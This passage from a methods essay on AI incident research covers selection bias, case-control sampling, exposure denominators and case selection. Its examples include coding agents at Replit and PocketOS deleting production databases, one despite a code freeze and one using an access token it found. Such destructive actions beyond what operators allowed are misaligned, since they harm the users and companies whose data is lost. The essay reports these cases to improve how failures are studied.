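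The collection supplies only the number on the left. More records make that number more precise but don't separate the three factors on the right. Suppose a researcher finds odds of 20 and believes that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of all deployments lack review, which means population odds between 2 and 9. The researcher also thinks the reporting ratio is between 1 and 5. The risk ratio could then be as high as 20 / (2 × 1) = 10 or as low as 20 / (9 × 5) = 0.44, so missing review might multiply the failure rate by ten or cut it by more than half. If a survey established that the population odds were 4, the range for the risk ratio would narrow to between 1 and 5.

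The identity also shows how strong a reporting effect would have to be to account for a result on its own. In World 2, dividing the odds of 16 by the population odds of 4 gives 4. So if missing review had no effect on failure, failures without review would have to be four times as likely to be recorded as failures with it. A researcher who has examined the filters can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

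Medical research on smoking faced this problem. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) cited an American study in which only 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers. That figure would mean little if nearly all men smoked, so Doll and Hill also looked at patients without lung cancer. A *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), reported that 0.3% of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 4.2% of the comparison group.

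Smokers thus made up 99.7% of the cancer group and 95.8% of the comparison group, so the odds of being a smoker were about 332 to 1 in the first and 23 to 1 in the second. If the comparison patients smoked about as much as men in general, and smokers with cancer were no more likely to enter the study than non-smokers with cancer, smoking multiplied the rate of lung cancer by about 14 or 15. A condition found in nearly every failure may therefore be a powerful cause or no cause at all, and it is impossible to tell which from failure records alone. Incident researchers can also compare cases with non-cases, a technique called case-control sampling.

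### What failures alone can establish

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba go further, writing in a textbook that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it. Collier and Mahoney quote this claim and disagree with it, and such cases can still support several kinds of claim.

The simplest inference is that a failure is possible. The Replit deletion refutes the claim that instructions reliably stop a coding agent from deleting live data, even if we don't know the failure rate. Likewise, the two World 1 records with human review refute the claim that review always prevents failure.

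An incident at a company that had access limits and monitoring shows that these safeguards were not enough, not that they are useless. The two conclusions are easy to confuse, and Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, found this mistake in Richard Lebow's research on international crises. Lebow listed four conditions that a country must meet to deter an opponent, including a carefully defined commitment that it has communicated and can defend. In eight of 13 crises, the country met all four and deterrence still failed, which Lebow took as evidence against deterrence theory. But necessary conditions only make success possible, so these eight crises showed that meeting the conditions did not guarantee success. In the other five, a condition was missing and deterrence failed, as the theory predicted.

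Failures can also show what the system did, in what order, and which barrier was missing. Geddes accepts that studies that include only failures are ideal for digging into details and finding plausible causes. An investigator can also use them to reason about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a permission check would have stopped a particular deletion command. If it would have, the investigator has explained that one deletion without a comparison case.

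However, studying a case closely does not remove selection bias. In Collier and Mahoney's example, someone who investigated a high-performing government with little civic engagement might correctly find that wealth made the difference, but would be wrong to assume that wealth matters as much, and engagement as little, for governments in general. Case researchers are especially prone to this error because they are good at discovering new explanations. Collier and Mahoney suspect that it affected Michael Porter's study of industrial competitiveness, which covered ten successful trading nations and concluded that each nation's issues were unique. Investigators of famous AI incidents may also find a rare combination of circumstances each time, partly because ordinary failures seldom become famous.

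Researchers can also learn from differences among failures. Database deletions, for example, differ in whether the agent could reach the backups. Suppose a collection of 100 deletions had the following invented figures.

| | Agent could reach the backups | Agent could not |
|---|---|---|
| Data permanently lost | 45 | 15 |
| Data recovered | 10 | 30 |

The odds that the agent could reach the backups are 3 to 1 among the permanent losses and 1 to 3 among the recovered deletions, a ninefold difference. Because both kinds of deletion come from the same population of sessions, dividing one set of odds by the other cancels the odds of access in that population, which are usually the hardest figure to find. Whatever factor access to backups multiplies the rate of recovered deletions by, it multiplies the rate of permanent losses by nine times that factor.

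This comparison is also unaffected by some kinds of uneven coverage. If journalists covered permanent losses three times as often as recovered ones, whether or not the agent could reach the backups, the factor would still be nine. It would change if journalists were especially interested in recovered deletions where the backups had been at risk. We also cannot tell from this comparison whether access makes deletions more frequent overall, since access might only make them worse. If the outcome is measured on a scale of severity and the collection omits mild cases, the flattening that Collier and Mahoney describe occurs again.

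### Testing whether a condition is necessary

The best defense of failure-only samples is that they can test whether a condition is necessary for failure. If a condition C is necessary for failure F, every failure must show it, so P(C | F) = 1. A single failure without C would refute the claim, but a successful deployment could not, even if it had C. Dion therefore argues that selecting on the outcome is the right way to look for a counterexample.

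Which evidence counts therefore depends on the claim. Geddes tested Skocpol's theory in Latin America and found seven heavy defeats in war that were not followed by revolution within 20 years, one that was (Bolivia's), and two revolutions that followed no such defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979). The seven defeats count against the claim that an outside threat is sufficient for revolution. They are irrelevant to the claim that a threat is necessary, which depends instead on whether Mexico and Nicaragua faced one. Geddes conceded that a looser definition of threat might include those two, but said it would also add dozens of country-years (single years in single countries) with a threat and no revolution. Dion replied that those extra cases would not matter to a claim of necessity either.

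Dion also calculated how many cases such a test needs. He gave even odds to C being necessary, so that every failure shows it, and to C not being necessary but a share *a* of failures showing it anyway. After *n* failures that all show C, the probability that C is necessary is 1 / (1 + aⁿ). If *a* is one-half, a single case raises the probability from 50% to 67%, four raise it to 94%, and five take it past 95%. The table gives Dion's figures for reaching 95%, both for a strictly necessary condition and for one that holds in 95% of failures.

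| Share of failures that would show the condition anyway | Cases needed if strictly necessary | Cases needed if it holds in 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 70% | 8 | 10 |
| 80% | 13 | 17 |
| 90% | 29 | 52 |

Many conditions that people blame for AI failures belong near the bottom, not among the small numbers near the top that make this method attractive. If 80% of deployments lack human review and review has no effect on failure, about 80% of failures will lack it too. Five failures in a row without review would then be unremarkable, because the chance of that is about one in three.

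An upper bound on the share of exceptions, meaning failures that lack the condition, is another way to express the remaining doubt, and it doesn't require a rival hypothesis. Suppose that 20 failures all show the condition. If the true share of exceptions were q, the chance of seeing none in 20 cases would be (1 − q)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 14%, so the 95% upper bound is about one failure in seven. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 failures, all showing the condition.

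Even that bound holds only if the 20 cases are a fair sample of all failures of the kind in question. In World 1, 20 of the 100 failures had human review, so the true share of exceptions was 20%. But only two of the 42 records had human review. Someone who drew 20 of those records at random would have about a 27% chance of finding no exceptions. If they found none, they would report an upper bound of 14%, which is below the true share of 20%.

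Researchers can introduce the same problem themselves. If they believe that poor oversight is necessary for a failure and search the collection for the word "oversight", they will mostly find cases that fit. Dion suspects a subtler version in Skocpol's work. Skocpol chose France partly through reading on political development in Western Europe, a literature that already emphasized crises of the state, the supposed cause of revolution.

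### Conditions that are necessary but useless

A condition can pass the test for necessity without explaining the outcome. Dion's example is oxygen, without which nobody could hold a presidential election. Every AI failure likewise needs electricity, but so does every successful use. These conditions are necessary but trivial, because they are equally present when the outcome does not occur. Configurational methods, which compare combinations of conditions across cases, include measures for identifying trivial conditions.

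Other conditions appear in every case without being necessary. Dion notes that graduation ceremonies precede every presidential election, but elections do not depend on them. An incident collection's rules and filters can create such patterns. For instance, someone noticed the harm in every recorded incident, but the harm could have occurred unnoticed.

Comparing failures with successes does not fully solve the problem. A researcher who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that oxygen is not a necessary condition and that election-night television programs are, because the programs appear on nearly every election night and hardly ever otherwise. A company's public apology could be mistaken for a cause of AI failure in the same way. To rule it out, the researcher has to know that the apology came after the failure, or that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could have caused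 the failure.

Dion suggests two precautions. One is to define the condition tightly, since a researcher who decides afterward what would have been adequate can find "inadequate oversight" in almost any failure. "No person approved the command before it ran" is easier to refute. The other is to choose failures that differ as much as possible in other ways. If a robotaxi crash, a wrong credit decision and a deleted database all share a condition, they have fewer irrelevant similarities to rule out than three cases involving the same coding agent.

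Researchers still disagree about whether the successes can be ignored. Seawright (2002) argues in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* that every case in a carefully defined population helps to test a necessary condition, including cases without the outcome. Earlier authors reached the opposite view by assuming that the overall frequency of the outcome, or of the condition, was the same under each hypothesis they compared, a restriction Seawright considers generally inappropriate. In a reanalysis of two well-known studies, sampling from all relevant cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only cases with the outcome.

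The human-review example shows why successes can help. Suppose that deployments without review fail at a rate of 1%, and that 2,000 deployments with review produce no failures. If review made no difference, about 20 of them should have failed, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a billion. Twenty recorded failures that all lacked review would be much weaker evidence. If review made no difference and 80% of deployments lacked it, the chance of that result would be about 1%. Seawright therefore has the better argument wherever a researcher can observe the successes. Dion's method remains useful where only failures are available, if they are a fair sample and the condition is not already common.

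### When only the successes survive

Studying only successes leads to the opposite mistake. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Jerker Denrell (2003) points out that managers learn mostly from companies that still exist. Books and the business press also favor successful companies. Risky practices can therefore seem to improve performance even if they are unrelated to it across all companies.

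Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year, while half of 100 bold companies earn 25% and the other half lose 15%. Both strategies earn 5% on average. If the companies with losses close, the surviving bold companies earn 25% and the cautious ones earn 5%, so boldness seems to improve results. A collection of failures would contain 50 bold companies and no cautious ones, so boldness would seem to cause failure. That conclusion is closer to the truth, since the bold companies do fail more often, but the collection doesn't show that boldness also produced the highest earnings.

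The same could happen with AI agents. Companies that gave an agent broad access and saved months of work will recommend giving agents broad access, while incident collections will include some of the companies that did the same and lost their data. Adding the enthusiastic accounts to the incident records would not give a researcher a proper comparison group, because the ordinary deployments between these two extremes would still be missing.

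Hindsight also affects how people describe what was done. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports Denrell's remark that people call a decision "visionary management" if it turns out well and "reckless" if it turns out badly, even when the behavior was essentially the same. Labels such as "insufficient safeguards", which the OECD monitor attached to one of the database deletions, may also reflect hindsight. It is safer to record what the safeguards were, from documents written before the failure where possible, and to judge whether they were sufficient only when the same facts are available for deployments that went well.

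## Adding cases that did not fail and measuring exposure

Deployments that went well are the most common kind and the least documented, so a researcher has to search for them. It helps to decide first which systems could have failed, because researchers can't learn what prevents a failure from a system that was incapable of it.

### Who could have failed

Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to choose negative cases (those without the outcome) only where the outcome was possible. Canada had no social revolution in 1890, but including it would add little to a study of revolutions. Similarly, chatbots that cannot run commands cannot delete a database, so including any number of them would not help explain why coding agents do.

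Irrelevant cases can also distort the result. Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, warns that they inflate correlations, because a case with neither the suspected cause nor the outcome seems to confirm the theory. According to *Appendix F*, which explains how a study of government intervention chose its negative cases, Mahoney and Goertz worry that irrelevant cases hide a real relationship. Both can happen. For example, a researcher who suspects that coding agents delete data more often when no person approves their commands could inflate or hide that relationship by adding 1,000 chatbots to the comparison.

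| Cases compared (invented figures) | Failures without approval | Failures with approval | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 coding agents | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2 |
| The same, plus 1,000 chatbots coded as "with approval" | 10 of 100 | 5 of 1,100 | 22 |
| The same, plus 1,000 chatbots coded as "without approval" | 10 of 1,100 | 5 of 100 | 0.18 |

A chatbot has no commands to approve, so either coding is defensible, but the choice determines whether missing approval looks catastrophic or protective.

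Deciding which cases could have failed usually means narrowing a population step by step. Ragin's example is mass protest against austerity imposed by the International Monetary Fund. The candidates might be all less developed countries, only those with high debt, only those that had recently negotiated over it, or only those under severe conditions. For database deletions, a researcher could go from all users of AI to users of coding agents, then to sessions in which the agent could run commands on a live system, and finally to sessions in which it held credentials that permit deletion. Each step makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. After the last step, every case has those credentials, so the researcher can no longer estimate their effect. The criteria for which cases could have failed should therefore not include the condition being tested.

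When possibility is a matter of degree, as it often is, Mahoney and Goertz have the analyst choose and defend a cutoff on each variable, often a fairly high one. *Appendix F* criticizes such choices as subjective. It tried the median and then the average as cutoffs, but either one removed very few cases because the study had already defined its population by sector and size. It then drew four cases at random from those in which an intervention had been most likely. An incident researcher who can examine only a few successful deployments could likewise draw at random from those that most resembled the failures beforehand.

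In *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence*, Schoon, Melamed and colleagues (2019) search for combinations of conditions under which a rare outcome never occurs in the data. They then remove the matching cases, treating the outcome as impossible there. In simulations this removed between 17% and 79% of the cases without removing any in which the outcome occurred. But a combination may be free of failures by chance. The simulations required only two matching cases, and if 1% of deployments fail, there is a 98% chance that two chosen at random will both be free of failure. For their real data, on violent infighting within governments, Schoon and colleagues required a combination to cover at least 10% of the cases without infighting. But there were only 14 outbreaks in 5,155 country-years, and a randomly chosen tenth of the data would include none of them about 23% of the time.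 Knowledge of how a system works is a safer basis for calling a failure impossible.

### Where to find comparison cases

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment registers, such as government lists of algorithms in use | Systems listed whether or not they later failed | Private systems are usually missing, and entries go out of date |
| Procurement records | Dates, suppliers and contract terms written before the outcome | A contract does not prove that anyone used the system |
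| Logs of sessions or test runs | Failures and non-failures recorded in the same way | The company controls access and decides what to log |
| Matched products | Detailed comparison with a similar system | The researcher can pick a match that suits the theory |

The failures and the comparison cases must come from the same population. If the comparison cases come from a register of government systems, the researcher should keep only incidents involving systems on that register. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups may only reflect how governments differ from companies. The cases should also date from around the same time, because a 2024 coding agent is a poor comparison for one that failed in 2026.

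A register rarely shows which systems failed in private, so a few of the supposed successes will be unrecorded failures. This does little harm when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 170 deployments would contain one or two failures.

Researchers who want to study a handful of cases closely usually match products. They choose cases that are alike in most respects but had different outcomes, then look for the factor that differs. Pavone describes this logic, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, in *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis*. For example, two coding agents might use the same language model and serve similar customers, but only one has deleted live data. If only the agent that didn't delete data has a permission check, that check is the likely explanation for the difference.

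One pair of cases is weak evidence when failure depends partly on chance, because the agent that did not fail may have been lucky. Pavone adds that a static comparison can miss the order and pace of events, and the possibility that different routes lead to the same outcome. In a table, a company that added its permission check after a deletion would look the same as one that had always had the check.

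A successful case can be informative even if it doesn't closely match a failure. *Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen, 2017) suggests checking whether the mechanism that supposedly produced an outcome was also present where the outcome did not occur. For example, investigators might blame a deletion on an agent that misread a vague instruction. If logs show that other agents with the same access misread similar instructions and deleted nothing, the explanation is incomplete, and the theory must also include whatever stopped those agents.

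Ragin does not think every study needs cases without the outcome. A researcher who asks how an outcome comes about can start with cases that have it and look for what they share, whereas predicting who will have it requires both kinds. The distinction is fair, but Ragin's own example shows how easily a researcher can slip from the first task into the second. In hypothetical data on business graduates, 82% of those earning over $100,000 had taken three or four accounting courses, which Ragin calls a strong connection. There would be no connection if 82% of the lower earners had also taken three or four.

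### Case-control sampling

A random sample of deployments is an inefficient way to study rare failures. If 0.85% of deployments fail, a random sample of 1,000 will include about eight or nine failures. Case-control sampling takes all the available failures (the cases) and a separate random sample of non-failures (the controls).

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended this design to political scientists studying war, which is rare in their data. King and Zeng's own data set had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, and only 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war. Keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little precision. A scholar adding a variable can save about 99% of the cost of collecting it, excluding fixed costs, and spend the money on measuring it properly.

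We can add controls, which are deployments that did not fail, to the two invented worlds. Each world has 10,000 deployments, 8,000 of them without human review. In World 1, review made no difference to the failure rate, but failures without review were five times as likely to be recorded. In World 2, review cut the failure rate by three quarters, and every failure was recorded. In both worlds, about 80% of the deployments that did not fail had no review, so a random sample of 170 controls would contain about 136 without review and 34 with it.

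| | World 1, no review | World 1, review | World 2, no review | World 2, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 40 | 2 | 80 | 5 |
| Sampled non-failures | 136 | 34 | 136 | 34 |

The odds ratio is the odds of lacking review among the failures divided by the same odds among the controls. In World 2 it is (80 × 34) / (5 × 136) = 4, which matches the true risk ratio. In World 1 it is (40 × 34) / (2 × 136) = 5, although the true risk ratio is 1.

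The odds among records equal the population odds multiplied by the risk ratio and the reporting ratio. Controls let us estimate the population odds (136 / 34 = 4), and dividing by that estimate leaves the product of the two ratios. **Controls make up for the missing non-failures, but they do not correct for uneven reporting.** In World 1, the resulting 5 is entirely due to reporting bias. A significance test would not reveal this bias, because the 95% confidence interval, about 1.2 to 22, excludes 1.

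Beyond a few controls per case, adding more usually improves precision only slightly. With 170 controls, the 95% interval in World 2 is about 1.5 to 10.6. Investigating all 9,915 non-failing deployments would narrow it only to about 1.6 to 10, because the main source of uncertainty is the small number of failures that had review, just five. King and Zeng suggest that researchers will seldom want more than roughly two to five controls per case. They recommend starting with equal numbers of cases and controls, then adding controls until the estimates are precise enough.

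An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when failures are rare. If 40% of deployments without review failed and 10% of those with review failed, the risk ratio would be 4 but the odds ratio would be 6. According to King and Zeng (2002), medical researchers long relied on this assumption of rarity and later began switching to density sampling. Each time a failure occurs, the researcher draws controls from the cases still at risk at that moment. Density sampling also suits AI incidents because it compares each failure with systems in use at the same time.

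### Controls that pass the same filters

King and Zeng describe a classic version of the reporting problem. A researcher compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have liver cancer. The patients have the disease, but they also sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so anything that leads people to do those things will look like a cause of cancer. One solution is to draw the controls from people who took the same test and did not have the disease, though the results then apply only to people who would take such a test. Another is to measure whatever affected selection and adjust for it.

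The first solution can work for AI incidents. Suppose reporting in World 1 is uneven because the collection includes failures only from companies with a public status page. Half the deployments without review have such a page, compared with a tenth of those with review. The researcher could then draw controls only from deployments with status pages. Of those that did not fail, 3,960 have no review and 198 have it, so the odds among the controls are 20, the same as among the recorded failures. This gives the correct odds ratio of 1.

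This repair works only if the researcher can apply the same filter to deployments that never failed. The researcher can check any deployment for a status page, because the page exists before any failure. But if failures with review are missing because reviewers catch them early and the company settles with the customer, the researcher cannot apply that filter to controls, because a deployment that never failed has nothing to settle. The researcher can then only consider how large the reporting ratio might be. An odds ratio of 5 implies that missing review at least doubles the failure rate only if failures without review are at most 2.5 times as likely to be recorded as failures with it.

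### From odds ratios to failure rates

Case-control data also exaggerate how often systems fail, because the researcher chooses how many failures and non-failures to include. In the World 2 sample, 85 of 255 deployments failed, or one in three, while the true share was 85 in 10,000.

Researchers usually analyze such data with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of failure:

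ln[P(F) / (1 − P(F))] = β₀ + β₁x

Here x is 1 if the deployment lacks review and 0 if it has it. The intercept, β₀, is the log odds of failure with review, and the slope, β₁, is the logarithm of the odds ratio. King and Zeng explain that sampling by outcome leaves the slope usable but shifts the intercept. To correct it, one subtracts

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the true share of failures in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. In World 2, τ is .0085 and ȳ is 1/3, so the correction is ln(116.6 × 0.5) = ln(58.3), or about 4.07. The figure of 58.3 has a simple meaning: 170 controls represent 9,915 non-failures, so each one stands for about 58.

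| World 2 | Log odds with review | Failure rate with review | Failure rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −1.92 | 12.8% | 37.0% |
| After correction | −5.98 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The corrected rates match the true ones. In World 1 the same correction would leave the odds ratio at 5, because it changes only the intercept.

For most AI failures, nobody knows τ. Software from IQSS, Harvard's institute for quantitative social science, accepts a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. If a researcher in World 2 knew only that between 0.5% and 2% of deployments fail, the estimated failure rate without review would lie between about 0.6% and 2.3%. The odds ratio would still be 4, so the researcher can learn what multiplies the risk without knowing how large it is.

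King and Zeng also point out that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations. They offer a second correction for this. Many studies of AI incidents will have samples below about 200, however, and *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports evidence that this correction goes somewhat too far at that size. The paper recommends penalized regression instead.

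### Asking a question that has a denominator

To tell whether a kind of failure is becoming more common, a researcher needs the number of failures and the exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in at least two periods. Comparing deployments with and without a condition does not show this change over time. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

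In their question about chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between chatbots and users in the United States, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The opportunity is a user's request for support. The risk event is a reply that encourages self-harm or suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. A question about teenagers, or about deaths by suicide, would need different numbers and might have a different answer.

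The researcher then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence.

| Tier | Method | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Survey results multiplied by census figures |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Used when no public data support even a rough estimate |
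| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

The second tier uses incident records as a lower bound on harm, since the true harm cannot be smaller than the recorded harm. The weaker of the two estimates determines confidence in the result.

Mengesha and colleagues call a trend escalating if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and receding if both are falling. The trend is mitigating if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and concentrating if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. If the evidence does not establish the direction, the trend is unclassifiable. A mitigating trend can involve more victims every year, because these labels do not describe the amount of harm.

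### Chatbots and self-harm

No source counts the conversations that the self-harm question covers, so Mengesha and colleagues built a second-tier estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% in the United States, and scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to every platform and month. They then multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI considered undesired, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

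| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | .60 | .33 | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by two thirds while the rate of harm fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the increase might conclude that chatbots were handling these conversations worse.

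The annual totals also hide changes during 2025. On these assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week had a harmful response in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%), and about 29,000 did in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The annual total rose mainly because the number of users grew quickly for seven months before the improved models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise that reverses within a period.

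The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's percentages. These describe responses to "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, so they probably overstate the share of harmful responses in ordinary ones. This affects the trend less if the overstatement was similar in both years. A bigger problem is that the estimate also applies the percentages to OpenAI's competitors, which published nothing comparable and received about 40% of chatbot traffic by late 2025. If the competitors had not improved at all, the share of harmful responses at the end of the year would have been about 29% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 60%) instead of 8%, and the rate would still have fallen, but by much less. The average could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers on character platforms, which are designed to be engaging and tend to agree with their users.

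Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. They used 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, simulated many possible values, and classified the trend each time. They report that the trend was mitigating in 58.6% of simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6%, and escalating in 9.8%.

Under the model, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 84%, not 58.6%. The lower figure reflects a final adjustment, which moves probability to "unclassifiable" whenever the simulations differ in the direction of the trend. Before the adjustment, the probabilities are about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable. The adjustment reduces the combined probability of mitigating and escalating to about 68%, the difference between 82% and 14%, and the rest becomes unclassifiable.

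The uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. A factor of 3 for harm would reduce the probability of "mitigating" to about 39%. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of harmful responses. If the number of users were 30% too high, both would be 30% too high and the rate would not change. The rate's uncertainty comes mainly from OpenAI's percentages and how far they apply elsewhere, and a single factor for total harm represents this poorly. The direction of the trend is plausible, but the decimal places in the probabilities mean very little.

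### Denominators that miss the opportunity for harm

A denominator is useful only if it counts actual opportunities for the harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many people in the United States are wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The right denominator for that question is the number of arrests based on facial-recognition leads, which nobody publishes. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police do most of this work, and no one systematically counts their searches.

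The best substitute was the share of jurisdictions whose police use the technology. It was 20% in 2020 (54 of 268 sampled cities), and extrapolation gives a range of 25% to 56% for 2025. This measure counts a city that runs one search a year the same as a city that runs one every hour. The count of wrongful arrests is also poor. Matching records in the AI Incident Database gave a minimum of six in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented only two in each of those years. Mengesha and colleagues could not reliably estimate the true total from these figures, so they called the trend unclassifiable.

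Measuring exposure to deliberate attacks raises a similar problem. About 249 million American adults use the internet and could encounter a deepfake investment scam, but that number has barely changed since 2023, while the number of attempted scams has probably grown. Dividing the number of victims by the number of internet users would make the scams look more effective even if people were getting better at recognizing them.

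### Automated driving

Automated driving has better data because companies must report crashes and the opportunity for harm is easy to define as miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues divided the number of reported crashes by the estimated mileage.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

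Crashes nearly doubled, but the crash rate fell by about 42%. The simulation gives 91% mitigating. This result is much firmer than the one for chatbots, mainly because the crash counts have an uncertainty factor of only 1.1.

The mileage is less certain than the number of crashes. The industry association's figures ended in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the rest from announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo, which imply that it had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. To scale this up to the whole industry, they averaged Waymo's share of miles (49%) with its share of crash reports (68%). Using a share of crashes to estimate miles assumes that all companies crash equally often per mile, which is questionable in a study of crash rates. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% alone, and about 7.5 using 68% alone. Both are below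 the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell still holds, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

These figures show a trend within automated driving, but they don't establish whether the cars are safer than human drivers. A fair comparison would need human crashes per mile on similar roads, counted the same way. Suppose that people crash 10 times per million miles in cities and twice on highways, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of 6. Robotaxis that drive only in cities and crash 8 times per million miles would look worse than the human average, although they crash less often than people do in cities. Crashes may also be reported differently. A driver who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody, while a robotaxi company has to report any collision that meets the regulator's criteria. If human drivers reported only half of their 10 city crashes, robotaxis would appear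 to crash 60% more often than people in cities, when they actually crash 20% less often.

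## Choosing which incidents to study in depth

Failure rates can show that robotaxis crash less often than they used to, but not how a particular crash happened. For that, researchers have to examine individual incidents using logs, company postmortems and the accounts of the people involved. This is slow, so a study can usually cover only a handful of incidents, and its findings depend heavily on which ones are chosen.

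Random selection can work badly when only a few incidents are chosen. Five drawn at random from a large collection might well include none that involve a coding agent. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 of five cases from a population with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.5. Both sets of samples were about right on average, but the sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 for the large samples and 0.128 for the small ones. Roughly a third of the small samples therefore missed the true average by more than 0.128.

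### Letting an open question pick the next case

The best-known alternative is theoretical sampling, which means choosing the next case for what it can add to a developing theory. In *Theoretical Sampling*, a chapter of their 1967 book, the sociologists Glaser and Strauss describe an analyst who collects, codes and analyzes material at the same time, and uses the results to decide what to look for next. Coding means labeling a passage with the general idea it illustrates. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) describes a different order for testing a hypothesis, in which the analyst codes all the relevant data before analyzing them.

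The coding-agent deletions show how theoretical sampling might work. At Replit, the agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze. A researcher might label this "ban without a barrier" and wonder whether the ban made any difference. The researcher would then look for a deletion with no such ban beforehand, and the one at PocketOS is a candidate. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the agent used an access token it had found, and that the company hadn't realized what the token allowed.

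The researcher now has a second label, "unknown access", and wants to know whether agents also delete data when their operators know the agents can reach the live system. Grigorev was using an agent for a server migration, so that deletion is a good one to study next.

A list drawn up in advance would not have produced this order. Glaser and Strauss accept this, because a group of cases may be useful for only one comparison. The drawback is that the choice of incidents depends on where the analyst starts and what the analyst notices, and they say that what an analyst notices is partly a matter of temperament. Someone who began with PocketOS might have studied access tokens and never asked about bans.

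### Treating each case as an experiment

The management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt turned theoretical sampling into a more orderly procedure, which *Building Theories from Case Study Research* (Eisenhardt, 1989) sets out step by step. It begins with a question that has no obvious answer, which *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?* (Eisenhardt, 2021) defines as one on which theory and evidence are scarce or conflicting. For example, a researcher might ask why some operators recover their data after an agent deletes it and others don't, but whether the agent needed access to the database to delete it would not qualify.

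The researcher then chooses cases that suit the question. One common design uses "polar types", otherwise similar cases with sharply different outcomes. In a study of British companies, researchers at Warwick picked one clearly successful and one unsuccessful firm in each of four markets. Jeffrey Martin and Eisenhardt compared successful and unsuccessful collaborations within each of six software firms, so differences between firms could not explain the results. An equivalent pair of AI incidents would be two deletions by the same coding tool, only one of which the operator could reverse.

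Each case then serves as a separate experiment, which may repeat or contradict the one before. The researcher checks whether the proposed explanation holds in each case instead of averaging across cases. Eisenhardt gives an example from a study of politics among top executives. The researchers had proposed that political coalitions keep the same members, but one company, whose executive team was new, didn't fit. After finding the same pattern in another company, they revised the theory to say that coalitions become more stable over time. In a survey of 500 companies, they would probably have missed the exception because it would have been absorbed into the error term.

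Ideally, a researcher stops adding cases at "theoretical saturation", when new ones teach little that is new. In practice, time and money often set the limit. The 1989 article says there is no ideal number of cases but that four to ten usually works well. With fewer than four, it is hard to build a complex theory, and with more than ten, the material becomes hard to handle. Many readers took this as a rule, but the 2021 essay rejects that reading. It calls the statement "usually about eight" incorrect and cites studies with as few as two cases and as many as 29. A single case can also contain several smaller ones. The 19 actions by two models that the UK AI Security Institute documented, for instance, share one incident number but could supply many comparisons.

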